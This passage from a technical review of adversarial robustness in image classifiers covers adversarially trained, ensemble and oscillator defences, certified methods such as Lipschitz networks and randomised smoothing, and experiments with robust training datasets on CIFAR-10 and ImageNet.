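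The loss of clean accuracy has shrunk as datasets have grown. Between 2018 and 2024, the best robust model's clean accuracy rose from 87.14% to 93.68%, while its robust accuracy rose by almost 30 points. Much of the early loss therefore came from too little data and computation rather than from an unavoidable trade-off like the one Tsipras and colleagues proved for their artificial problem. The loss is still large on harder datasets such as CIFAR-100, where the ten most robust models average 74.87% clean accuracy, 21 points below the best standard model.

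### Attempts to narrow the gap

Combining two networks has produced the highest clean accuracy among the leading robust models. MixedNUTS (2024) takes a weighted average of the probabilities from an accurate standard network and a robust one. Suppose the robust network has a weight of 0.6 and, on an attacked image, gives the right label a probability of 90% and a wrong one 5%. Even if the standard network gives that wrong label 100%, the right label has the higher average, 0.54 to 0.43. On a difficult clean image, the robust network might give a wrong label 50% and the right one 40%, but if the standard network gives the right one 95%, the right label again has the higher average.

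This works only if the robust network is more confident when it is right under attack than when it is wrong on clean images. MixedNUTS rescales that network's outputs to widen the difference, without further training. RobustBench lists it at 95.19% accuracy on clean images and 69.71% under the strongest known attack. Single networks of the same size as its robust network, also trained with 50 million synthetic images, have about 93.3% clean and 71% robust accuracy. MixedNUTS gains about two points on clean images and loses about one on attacked ones, but it requires running two networks. A related method, adaptive smoothing, reaches 95.23% clean and 68.06% robust accuracy.

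Other researchers have changed the training procedure or the network. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 without added images, from Mądry's method to the modified version.

| Method | Network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAAT (2026) | ResNet-18 | 82.92% → 83.69% | 46.74% → 47.94% |
| RAAT (2026) | WideResNet-28-10 | 87.49% → 87.54% | 50.96% → 51.76% |
| A3 (2026) | ResNet-18 | 85.04% → 84.37% | 44.28% → 47.28% |
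| SIP-AT (2025) | ResNet-18 | 74.39% → 82.34% | 28.40% → 35.10% |
| SIP-AT (2025) | WideResNet-34 | 83.85% → 86.07% | 45.52% → 36.50% |

Wang and colleagues (2026) developed RAAT from an experiment on training images that the network classifies correctly but misclassifies after a perturbation of only a tenth of the usual maximum size. Weakening the attack on these images during training barely affected robustness and could improve clean accuracy, whereas weakening it on the remaining images badly damaged robustness. RAAT therefore uses smaller perturbations on the easily flipped images. It also trains the network so that its output for a blend of two attacked versions of an image matches the same blend of its outputs for the unattacked versions. Robustness and clean accuracy both improve slightly, but the clean-accuracy gain on the larger network is well within the variation between runs.

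Gonçalves and colleagues' A3 module rescales a network's internal signals to weaken those that perturbations exploit. It raised accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack by 9.5 points, from 49.12% to 58.66%, but by only three points under AutoAttack, a stronger test. An attack designed for the module could reduce the gain further.

SIP-AT, from Redgrave and Czajka, leaves the pixels that matter most for the label unperturbed during training, so that the network can keep using fragile but informative details. On ResNet-18, it made large gains in both clean and robust accuracy, but over a weak baseline. Wang and colleagues (2026) got 82.92% clean and 46.74% robust accuracy from the same architecture with Mądry's method, better than SIP-AT on both. On the WideResNet, where the baseline was much stronger, SIP-AT gained two points of clean accuracy and lost nine points of robust accuracy at 8/255.

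At a perturbation budget of 1/255, the same WideResNet gained about one point of robust accuracy. Redgrave and Czajka argue that such small budgets deserve more weight because people tend to notice larger changes. Their argument is reasonable for a system with a human operator, but many classifiers run without anyone looking at the images.

All these gains are small compared with the effect of more data. Wang and colleagues also combined RAAT with an existing training method and reached 82.76% clean and 51.65% robust accuracy on a PreActResNet-18. In 2021, *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* had already reached 87.35% and 58.50% with the same architecture by adding 100 million synthetic images. Wang and colleagues left out added images to keep their comparisons fair, but RAAT's design doesn't prevent developers from combining it with them.

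## Defences built into the model: unproven designs and certified ones

To avoid the computation that adversarial training takes, some researchers look for models that are "robust by design". The term covers two kinds of model. Some have an architecture that seems to resist attack because of how it computes, and only attacks can test that claim. Others are built in a way that can provide a certificate, which is a proof that no change within the perturbation budget can alter the model's prediction on a given input.

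### Ensemble everything everywhere

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) found that when they altered a picture so that a network's final layer mislabelled it, simple classifiers attached to most of the earlier layers still gave the right label. They therefore built a defence that combines predictions from many layers.

The defence copies each image at widths of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, enlarges the copies to full size and stacks them into one input. It also adds noise, small shifts and slight changes of contrast and colour, partly in imitation of the human eye's constant small movements. The network scores the classes at each layer, and a rule called CrossMax combines the scores. Suppose three layers score three classes for a picture of a cat, and an attacker has fooled only the third:

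| | Cat | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Layer 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Layer 3 (fooled) | 2 | 1 | 20 |
| Average | 3.7 | 2.3 | 7 |
| CrossMax | 0 | −1 | −4 |

Averaging the layers' scores lets one very confident layer make the answer "car". CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores. It then subtracts from each class's scores the highest score that class still has in any layer, and takes the median for each class, so the fooled layer no longer decides the result. For the layers of a real network, which differ in quality, CrossMax takes the third-highest value instead of the median.

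Fort and Lakshminarayanan combined three such networks, without adversarial training, and tested them with the version of AutoAttack for randomised models. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, robust accuracy was 71.88% on CIFAR-10 and 48.16% on CIFAR-100, compared with 73.71% and 42.67% for the best adversarially trained networks. Light adversarial training raised the ensemble's accuracy to 78.13% and 51.28%. The CIFAR-10 results came from only 128 images, so the 71.88% has a margin of error of about eight points.

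They were also confident because large perturbations computed against the model looked like the target class to people, and they hypothesised that a model with this property would be robust. They tested variants of CrossMax as well, and concluded that it was very unlikely to be masking gradients.

*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) reports severe gradient masking in that defence. In one test, the researchers replaced the network's last layer so that every image was guaranteed to have an adversarial example within the budget. The original attack should have found one every time, but did so only 60% of the time.

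CrossMax was one reason the defence was hard to test with gradient-based attacks. It makes each class's score depend mainly on one layer at a time, and that layer changes as the attack proceeds. Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended this to hinder attackers. To get around it, Zhang and colleagues computed their perturbations on a copy of the network that averaged the layers' scores, then tried the altered images on the real defence.

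| Attack, with each change added to the last | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, as in the original evaluation | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps instead | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Perturbations computed on the averaging copy | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Better settings and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with a second adaptive attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

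The starting figure for CIFAR-10 is 61.8% rather than 72% because the models behind the higher scores were not public. Zhang and colleagues trained single networks with the released code instead. They tested on 100 images, so the final figures could be off by six or seven points, but that error is much smaller than the falls of 51 and 34 points.

In the first version of the re-test, Fort found a bug that allowed perturbations ten times larger than the budget. To guard against such errors in the corrected PGD attack, Zhang and colleagues saved the finished images and evaluated them with a separate program.

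Combining layers has not worked elsewhere either. In *Rethinking Adversarial Examples*, a TU Wien thesis, Jabary (2025) trained ensembles of intermediate ResNet layers with noise and concluded that robustness with no added drawbacks was still unattainable without adversarial training.

### Networks of oscillators

A claim from September 2026 is harder to judge because it has had less testing. It builds on *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons* (2024), which replaces ordinary neurons with oscillators, each an arrow of length 1. At every step, the input and the neighbouring oscillators pull on the arrow, and the network rescales it to length 1. For example, an arrow that points straight up and is pulled equally strongly to the right ends up at 45 degrees. If a perturbation disturbs a few arrows, their neighbours may pull them back into alignment.

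Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, added a first training stage without labels, in which the network learns to predict its internal description of one altered view of an image from another. Ordinary training on labelled images follows. They call the combination oscillatory predictive learning and report the following results on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

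| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clean images | 86.81% |
| Square Attack | 81.81% |
| AutoAttack for randomised models | 76.63% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 76.10% |
| Perturbations made for an ordinary ResNet-50 | 70.59% |

On CIFAR-100, accuracy under the same version of AutoAttack was 50.44%. If these figures held, the method would beat the best adversarially trained networks. Its CIFAR-10 model needed about 1/358 as much training computation as the 73.71% network.

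The last row of the table shows that they do not quite hold. Perturbations made for a different network lowered accuracy more than attacks with full access to this one did. Athalye and colleagues list this as a warning sign of gradient masking. True robust accuracy is at most about 70.6%, six points below the headline figure, and Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may reduce it further.

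Habibi and colleagues' main test is also known to overestimate the robustness of randomised defences. They list DiffPure at 71.29% on this test, but Lee and Kim had reduced DiffPure to 46.84% using PGD with averaged gradients. Habibi and colleagues also ran PGD with averaging, but over only five random draws per step, whereas Zhang and colleagues used up to 100.

The robustness also depends on the dimension of the arrows. With two-dimensional arrows, the network scores 76.63% under attack. With four-dimensional arrows, it scores 92.06% on clean images but 0.03% under attack. Habibi and colleagues suggest that two-dimensional oscillators are so tightly coupled that an attacker cannot push features separately. Gradient masking would also explain the pattern, because the 2024 paper describes two-dimensional oscillators as noisy. An attacker could test this explanation by computing perturbations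 on the four-dimensional network and applying them to the two-dimensional one, much as Zhang and colleagues did with their averaging copy.

A version with fixed starting arrows scored 76.81%, so random starting arrows alone do not explain the result. That version would also be a good target for the full AutoAttack suite. Training may also be unstable, since two runs listed with identical settings scored 75.85% and 30.13% under attack. As of early December 2026, no outside team appears to have published an adaptive attack on the method.

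### Certificates from a limit on how fast scores change

A developer can avoid this uncertainty by limiting how fast the model's output can change as its input changes. A function has a Lipschitz constant of at most K if moving its input by a distance d never changes its output by more than K × d. Suppose a two-class model answers "cat" when its score is positive and "dog" when it is negative. If an image scores 0.6 and K is 2, an attacker needs a change with an ℓ2 length of at least 0.6/2, or 0.3, to bring the score down to zero. In general, the certified radius is the size of the score divided by K (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, *LipNeXt*, 2026).

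With more than two classes, the top class's lead over each other class replaces the single score. If the network's list of scores moves by at most d when the image moves by d, the gap between two scores can shrink by at most √2 × d. A lead of 0.4 over the second-highest class therefore gives a certified radius of 0.4/√2, or about 0.28.

Finding a small K for a deep network is difficult. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid upper bound, but for ten layers with a constant of 2 each, that bound is 1,024, which makes the certified radius close to zero. The true constant may be much smaller, because the next layer may shrink a direction that one layer stretches.

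Hu and colleagues avoid this by making the constant of every layer 1, so the product is also 1. Their network, LipNeXt, uses orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers without changing its length. It shifts some features to neighbouring positions in the image instead of using convolutions, and this also preserves length. Earlier networks of this kind stopped improving at modest sizes, but LipNeXt's accuracy was still rising at two billion parameters, the largest size trained.

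### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing can certify almost any classifier. The developer adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If that label has probability p under the noise, with p above one half, the certified ℓ2 radius is

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations (0.5 becomes 0, and 0.841 becomes 1).

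The formula comes from the worst case. Among all classifiers with the same p, the one whose label loses its majority soonest as the image moves in a given direction has a flat boundary at right angles to that direction. For noisy copies of the image to land on the correct side with probability p, the image must be σ × Φ⁻¹(p) away from that boundary. The label keeps its majority until the image reaches the boundary, so under any other classifier with the same p it keeps its majority for at least that distance.

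The developer has to estimate p from a sample. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses typical settings for CIFAR-10, with σ at 0.25, 10,000 noisy copies and a 0.1% chance of overestimating p. If 9,000 copies get the label "horse", p is at least about 0.89 with 99.9% confidence. Φ⁻¹(0.89) is about 1.23, so the radius is about 0.31. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, the radius is only about 0.80.

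More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to classify. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) tests an existing method by Carlini and colleagues that removes most of the noise with a diffusion model before classifying each copy. With σ at 0.25, the method labelled 86.61% of CIFAR-10 images correctly but certified none at a radius of 1. With σ at 1, it labelled 47.98% correctly and certified 19.34% at that radius. DiffPure also uses a diffusion model, but this method's certificates hold however well or badly the denoising works.

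Sun and colleagues proposed using a second smoothed network to choose the noise level for each image. The certificate covers only the radius within which both the chosen noise level and the predicted label stay the same. This approach beat the best earlier method of its kind at most radii, but using a single noise level of 0.5 for every image still certified more CIFAR-10 images at radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.25.

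### The best certified results

The table gives certified accuracy, the share of test images that a model labels correctly and certifies at the stated ℓ2 radius. The Lipschitz results come from Hu and colleagues, who added generated images for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The smoothing results come from Sun and colleagues, who tested Carlini and colleagues' method.

| Dataset | Method | Clean accuracy | ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy |
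|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz | 92.7% | 0.14 | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz | 92.7% | 0.42 | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing | 86.6% | 0.50 | 57.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Lipschitz | 63.6% | 0.14 | 55.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Lipschitz | 45.5% | 0.14 | 35.0% |
| ImageNet | Lipschitz | 57.0% | 0.14 | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | Lipschitz | 41.0% | 1.00 | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | Smoothing | 74.4% | 1.00 | 52.4% |

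Smoothing certifies more images at the larger radii. On CIFAR-10, it certifies a slightly larger share at a radius of 0.50 than the Lipschitz network does at 0.42. On ImageNet, it certifies more than twice as many images as the Lipschitz network at the same radius. The smoothed ImageNet classifier also benefits from large pretrained models.

Smoothing takes far more computation than a Lipschitz network when the model is in use. Sun and colleagues took about 14 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image with smoothing on a high-end graphics card, while a Lipschitz network needs a single pass. Smoothing's guarantee is also only probabilistic. With a 0.1% chance of error per image, up to about ten certificates in 10,000 could be wrong.

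### Between the certificate and the strongest attack

An adaptive attack cannot break a valid certificate, because the proof covers every permitted change. Gradient masking doesn't affect the certificate, since the proof doesn't depend on searching for adversarial examples. If someone fools a model on a certified image within the certified radius, there is an error in the proof or the software, or the certificate is one of the rare false ones that smoothing produces.

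For a given model, test set and budget, true robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under the best known attack. In some cases the gap is very small. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) lists a CIFAR-10 network trained with a method called SABR at 35.3% certified and 35.7% under attack, for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. No future attack within that budget can lower the second figure by more than 0.4 points. At 2/255, a SABR network is certified at 62.6% and scores 65.8% under attack.

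SABR belongs to a family of methods that pass ranges of values through the network. If one input can lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and another between 0.1 and 0.3, a neuron that computes twice the first minus the second must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The image is certified if the correct class scores higher than every other class in the worst case. The ranges tend to grow from layer to layer because the method ignores how values depend on each other. Subtracting the first input from itself, for example, gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2 instead of exactly 0. Training has to keep the ranges narrow, which restricts what the network can learn.

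This restriction greatly reduces accuracy at 8/255. The SABR network classifies only 52.0% of clean images correctly, while the best adversarially trained network scores 93.68% on clean images and 73.71% under AutoAttack. The adversarially trained network has no certificate, so its true robust accuracy could in principle be anywhere below 73.71%. But a future attack would have to more than halve that figure to reduce it to the certified network's level. Other methods do better than SABR at this budget, where *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes Lipschitz-based methods as the clear leaders.

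The ℓ2 certificates in the table cannot make up the difference. An ℓ2 certificate must have a radius of about 1.74 to cover the whole ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and Sun and colleagues' own method certifies only 8.83% of images at a radius of 1.75.

### When a certificate does not help

A certificate doesn't cover changes outside its threat model. BRONet, the network from the 2025 paper on reflector layers, is certified on 57.2% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.28, but its accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 is 21.0%. Both figures can be correct because the attack can make changes up to about six times as large, in ℓ2 norm, as those the certificate covers. Neither kind of certificate would cover an attacker who crops or rotates the image.

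The radius may also be too small to matter. Within an ℓ2 radius of 0.14 (36/255), an attacker can change one colour value by 36 brightness levels, or 1,296 values by one level each. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, that is about two-thirds of a level per value, and a radius of 1 on a 224-by-224 ImageNet image gives about the same change. An 8-bit image file cannot record changes that small.

The calculation behind a certificate can also rest on an approximation. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 76.1% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 3 in the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes to the input. The best earlier method in its comparison reached 29.2%. In addition to sampling, the new method passes the noise through a locally linear version of the network and fits a simpler distribution to the result. Real networks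 are not linear, so the 76.1% figure is a guarantee only if the method accounts for the errors in both steps.

Software can introduce errors even when the mathematics is right. Sun and colleagues had their proofs formalised in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, but this does not check the program that applies the theorem. Proofs also usually assume exact arithmetic, while computers round. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses this problem. Small errors can build up across a model. If each of 96 supposedly orthogonal (length-preserving) matrices stretched its input by 0.1%, the true Lipschitz bound would be 1.10 instead of 1, and every certified radius would be about 10% too large. LipNeXt's fast training method causes small errors of this kind, so Hu and colleagues make the matrices orthogonal again after each pass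 through the data.

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) takes the most cautious approach by proving that the certifying program itself is correct. On MNIST, the program certified 95.4% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.3, 0.3 points below the best unverified result. But it was tested on simple networks without convolutions, and its CIFAR-10 model labelled 57.7% of clean images correctly, about 30 points below the most advanced Lipschitz networks of the time.

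## Experiments that rewrite the training set and then train normally

Certified networks and unusual architectures change the model. Researchers have also tried to make models robust by rewriting the training images so that features an attacker can easily alter no longer predict the label.

### Useful features that an attacker can reverse

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) gave a precise definition of a fragile feature. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry an object looks. They scale each feature so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. For two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they define three kinds of feature:

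- A useful feature agrees with the label on average, so E[ y · f(x) ] is at least some positive number ρ.
- A robustly useful feature still agrees with the label after the worst permitted change, so E[ min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ) ] is at least some positive number γ.
- A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, but an attacker can make its average agreement with the label negative.

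Tsipras and colleagues' artificial problem contains both robust and non-robust features. With the earlier numbers (10,000 weak features and a budget of 0.06), the reliable feature x₁ has a usefulness of 0.90, which an attack reduces to 0.84. The average of the weak features, rescaled to a variance of 1, has a usefulness of 0.95, which the same attack reduces to −0.95. Standard training gives more weight to the weak features because their average is slightly more useful.

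Ilyas and colleagues argued that photographs also contain many useful, non-robust features. To test this, they gave each CIFAR-10 training image a random new label and perturbed the image slightly until a standard network predicted that label. Most of these labels would look wrong to a person. Yet a new network trained on the relabelled images classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in ordinary images of the assigned class.

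A second version rules out any help from visible shapes. Every image was given the label of the next class in the list, so all the cats were labelled "deer". A network that learned from shapes would therefore label a cat in the test set as a deer. The trained network still labelled 43.7% of test images correctly, which it could only have done using features that people don't notice.

### A dataset built from a robust network

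If non-robust features cause the vulnerability, removing them from the training images should help. Nobody can list the features in a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to choose which ones to keep:

1. Adversarially train a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.
2. Take a training image x and record its representation g(x), the list of numbers that enters the network's final layer.
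3. Take another training image at random, whatever its label, and adjust its pixels in 1,000 gradient steps until its representation is close to g(x).
4. Add the result to the new dataset with the label of x.

Suppose x shows a horse and the randomly chosen image shows a ship. The finished image has the horse's features, as measured by the robust network, and any other features come from the ship. Over the whole dataset, these other features come from every class equally, so they don't help predict the label. Shuffling the weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' problem has the same effect. The method assumes that adjusting the pixels doesn't introduce new non-robust features that match the label.

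The table shows results on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images under PGD. The control dataset came from the same procedure, but with a standard network in step 1.

| Training method and data | Clean | ℓ2 budget 0.25 | ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, robust dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
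| Standard, robust dataset started from random noise | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
| Standard, control dataset | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The control shows that the robustness came from the adversarially trained network rather than from the image rewriting itself. At a budget of 0.5, the two networks trained on robust datasets had only about 31% and 41% of the robust accuracy of the network used to make their data, and their clean accuracy was five to seven points lower.

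A network trained on the robust dataset loses some of its robustness on ordinary test images because they differ from the rewritten ones. Under attack with a budget of 0.25, one such network correctly classified 77.33% of its training images, 62.49% of new images rewritten in the same way, and 48.27% of ordinary test images.

The method still requires adversarial training before the dataset can be built. Rewriting 50,000 images then takes 50 million gradient computations, about as many as the attacks require in a typical adversarial training run.

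Ilyas and colleagues tested their result with up to 2,500 steps of PGD and with a different attack loss, and robust accuracy levelled off at about 48% for a budget of 0.25. Both attacks used the model's gradients. AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free attack, did not appear until the following year.

### Optimising the training images directly

Tsilivis and colleagues tried to produce a robust dataset without a robust network to copy. Their method, adv-KIP, adds an attack to an earlier algorithm called Kernel Inducing Points (KIP), which compresses datasets. It relies on the formula for kernel regression:

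f(x) = K(x, X)ᵀ K(X, X)⁻¹ Y

X is the set of training images and Y their labels. K(x, X) lists the similarity of a new image x to each training image, and K(X, X) lists the similarities among the training images.

For example, two training images with labels +1 and −1 and a similarity of 0.5 to each other get weights of 2 and −2 from the last two factors of the formula. A new image with similarities of 0.8 and 0.3 to them then scores 2 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.3 = 1, so the model labels it +1. If an attacker alters the image so that the similarities become 0.5 and 0.7, the score falls to −0.4 and the label changes. The defender can use the formula to calculate how slight changes to either training image would affect the attacked score, and then adjust the training images to raise that score without retraining.

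For CIFAR-10, adv-KIP starts with 40,000 training images. In each round it draws 10,000 other images, attacks them with PGD, and slightly changes the 40,000 training images to reduce the loss on the attacked images. It can also adjust the labels. The next round attacks the updated model, and the process ends when robust accuracy on a separate set of images stops rising.

The method worked for the kernel models themselves under PGD. On MNIST, a model fitted to 5,000 rewritten digits scored 96.31% on clean images and 76.62% under attack at a budget of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, the best kernel scored 60.14% on clean images and 36.30% under attack at 8/255. Datasets from the original KIP, which optimises only clean accuracy, gave almost no robustness.

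Tsilivis and colleagues then trained ordinary neural networks on the CIFAR-10 images. The table compares these networks with networks of the same architectures adversarially trained at a budget of 8/255.

| Network | adv-KIP: clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack | Adversarial training: clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 72.10% | 67.03% | 0.00% | 58.07% | 31.49% | 26.18% |
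| AlexNet | 68.87% | 49.06% | 0.89% | 44.35% | 24.41% | 18.95% |
| VGG11 | 74.88% | 53.18% | 0.27% | 69.69% | 24.88% | 24.09% |
| ResNet20 | 81.53% | 0.20% | 0.00% | 73.95% | 39.17% | 35.35% |

AutoAttack reduces the robust accuracy of the first three networks to below 1% when they are trained on the rewritten data, although under PGD they seem better than adversarially trained networks on both clean and attacked images. On MNIST, training on the rewritten data gives about 97% robust accuracy under PGD and 0% under AutoAttack, compared with 88.77% under AutoAttack after adversarial training. ResNet20 failed even under PGD, and Tsilivis and colleagues could not explain why.

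They also rebuilt the robust dataset of Ilyas and colleagues, this time from a network adversarially trained against an ℓ∞ attack. The small network trained on it scored 59.15% on clean images, 52.91% under PGD at 8/255 and 0.00% under AutoAttack. None of the other three networks exceeded 0.40% under AutoAttack.

### How overconfidence hides adversarial examples

On the small network trained on adv-KIP data, the AutoAttack component that follows gradients of the usual cross-entropy loss left accuracy at 66.33%. Each of the other three components reduced it to 0.03% or less, including Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Adversarial examples therefore existed for nearly every image, but the cross-entropy attack failed to find them for most images.

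Tsilivis and colleagues traced this to overconfidence, which can make the cross-entropy gradient too small for PGD to use, as in the earlier example of scores multiplied by 10. The networks trained on rewritten data were extremely confident on nearly every test image, including ones they misclassified. The adversarially trained network was much less confident, and its accuracy was slightly higher than its confidence.

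As training on the rewritten data continued, the loss and its gradient shrank towards zero on correctly classified test images but kept growing on misclassified ones. Adversarial training instead lowered the loss on both groups. The small network trained on the adv-KIP data became resistant to PGD only after about 250 passes, when its training loss had already reached zero. A network that already fits every training image can still reduce its loss slightly by becoming more confident, which would explain why the apparent robustness came so late.

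Standard training on the rewritten images was enough to produce gradient masking in these networks, even though they had no random steps or non-differentiable layers, which are its usual causes.

The way Tsilivis and colleagues chose their training settings may have made the masking worse. They trained most of the CIFAR-10 networks for up to 2,000 passes and chose the learning rate that gave the best accuracy under attack. They also used accuracy under PGD to decide when to stop training. If some settings produce uninformative gradients, this procedure will tend to select them. It would have been safer to use accuracy under AutoAttack, or at least Square Attack.

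### The dispute over data augmentation

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, objected that Tsilivis and colleagues had trained without data augmentation, the common practice of randomly flipping or cropping images. Ilyas and colleagues had used it in their CIFAR-10 experiments with the robust dataset. To measure its effect, Li and colleagues built a robust dataset from a network trained against an ℓ2 attack, trained a ResNet-18 on it in several ways, and tested each version with AutoAttack.

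| Augmentation | Clean | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.82% | 8.24% | 4.27% |
| Flips | 79.77% | 14.23% | 8.45% |
| Crops | 80.27% | 18.83% | 12.47% |
| Flips and crops | 81.79% | 19.49% | 12.37% |
| Flips, crops and colour changes | 82.51% | 20.76% | 12.76% |

Li and colleagues used budgets of 0.5 for ℓ2 and 4/255 for ℓ∞, while the near-zero results of Tsilivis and colleagues are for 8/255. The two teams' results largely agree when the budgets match. Tsilivis and colleagues also tested four networks at 4/255 on the ℓ2-based dataset that Ilyas and colleagues released. Without augmentation, accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 0.05% to 4.65%. Li and colleagues found 4.27%, also without augmentation, and adding flips and crops roughly tripled that figure.

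At 8/255, the same four networks scored at most 1.19%. Li and colleagues did not report results at that budget, but augmentation would probably preserve little robustness there, because the source network had trained against changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 0.5, and changing every value by 4/255 already gives a length of about 0.87.

The claim by Ilyas and colleagues holds up fairly well at the ℓ2 budget they originally used. They reported 21.85% robust accuracy under PGD at 0.5. Li and colleagues, who trained with flips and crops, found 19.49% under AutoAttack, although they used a different network and a newly built dataset. PGD was also a much more accurate test in this setting. At 4/255, Li and colleagues measured 14.35% under PGD and 12.37% under AutoAttack, a gap of two points, whereas Tsilivis and colleagues had often seen gaps of 25 points or more at 8/255. Augmentation may have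 prevented most of the masking, but so may shorter training, since Li and colleagues made only 50 passes through the data.

Even with augmentation, these networks are far less robust than the adversarially trained one in the original experiment, which scored 70.90% under PGD at the same ℓ2 budget.

### Robust datasets without labels

If robustness is a property of the data, it should persist when the network learns in a different way. Li and colleagues (2023) tested this with three kinds of self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from images without labels. Contrastive learning trains it to give similar descriptions to two altered views of the same picture. Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and a diffusion model learns to remove noise. The researchers then added a linear classifier to each network and trained the classifier on labelled images.

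None of the learning methods recovered much robustness from the rewritten images. On a robust dataset built from a network trained against an ℓ∞ attack, ordinary supervised learning gave 3.52% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, and contrastive learning gave 0.23%. When the source network had itself learned by adversarial contrastive learning, the worst of the four methods scored 1.16%. These accuracies are too low to be much use for comparing the methods.

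Li and colleagues also questioned whether non-robust features are as useful as Ilyas and colleagues had claimed. For each learning method, they divided the accuracy reached on rewritten CIFAR-10 images by the accuracy reached on the originals. With contrastive learning, the ratio was 0.791 for the robust dataset and 0.433 for one built from a standard network. Across the four learning methods, the lowest ratio was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Li and colleagues therefore described non-robust features as shortcuts that work for one kind of learning, similar to the planted patterns in backdoor attacks.

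This changes how useful non-robust features seem in general, but it does little to help defend a supervised classifier. Such a classifier will use any pattern that predicts the labels, whether or not it would help a diffusion model. The relabelling experiments of Ilyas and colleagues still show that ordinary images contain such patterns.

The experiments also don't show that removing non-robust features would be enough to make a model robust. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that Nakkiran had constructed adversarial examples that don't exploit such features. A network trained on a perfectly filtered dataset could still be vulnerable to those examples.

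### Distilling robustness into a few images

Since 2022, much of the work on robust datasets has also used dataset distillation. In their survey *The Evolution of Dataset Distillation*, Liu and Du (2025) describe distillation as condensing a large training set into a much smaller synthetic one that trains a network almost as well. For CIFAR-10, researchers commonly replace 5,000 real images per class with 1, 10 or 50 synthetic ones. Liu and Du list vulnerability to adversarial attacks among the field's unsolved problems.

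One approach copies the course of adversarial training. In *Robust Dataset Distillation by Matching Adversarial Trajectories*, Lai, Ding and colleagues (2025) adversarially train a network on the full dataset and save its parameters after each pass. They then start a second network from one of the saved points, train it for a few ordinary steps on the synthetic images, and measure how close it gets to a later saved point:

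L = ‖θ_synthetic − θ_later‖² / ‖θ_later − θ_start‖²

The loss is 0 if training on the synthetic images takes the network exactly to the later point, and 1 if the network ends up as far from that point as it started. The method, called MAT, repeatedly adjusts the synthetic images to lower this loss.

The simple version failed because the parameters changed too abruptly during adversarial training for a few images to reproduce the path. Lai and colleagues therefore replaced each saved point with a running average of the parameters. With ten CIFAR-10 images per class, a ten-step PGD attack at 4/255 gave these results:

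| Path copied | Clean | PGD at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 55.28% | 5.55% |
| Standard training, averaged | 51.65% | 7.03% |
| Adversarial training | 50.62% | 4.80% |
| Adversarial training, averaged | 53.03% | 11.85% |

With MAT, increasing the number of synthetic images per class from one to 50 raised clean accuracy from 35.96% to 62.86% but lowered accuracy under PGD from 14.33% to 10.72%.

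Lai and colleagues also report one result under AutoAttack, 12.21% at 4/255, compared with 8.21% for a method that ignores robustness. The caption describes ten images per class, but the clean accuracies match the results for one image per class. The comparison method also scored higher under AutoAttack than under PGD (6.48%), which makes the 12.21% less reliable because AutoAttack contains an improved version of PGD and should have been the harder test.

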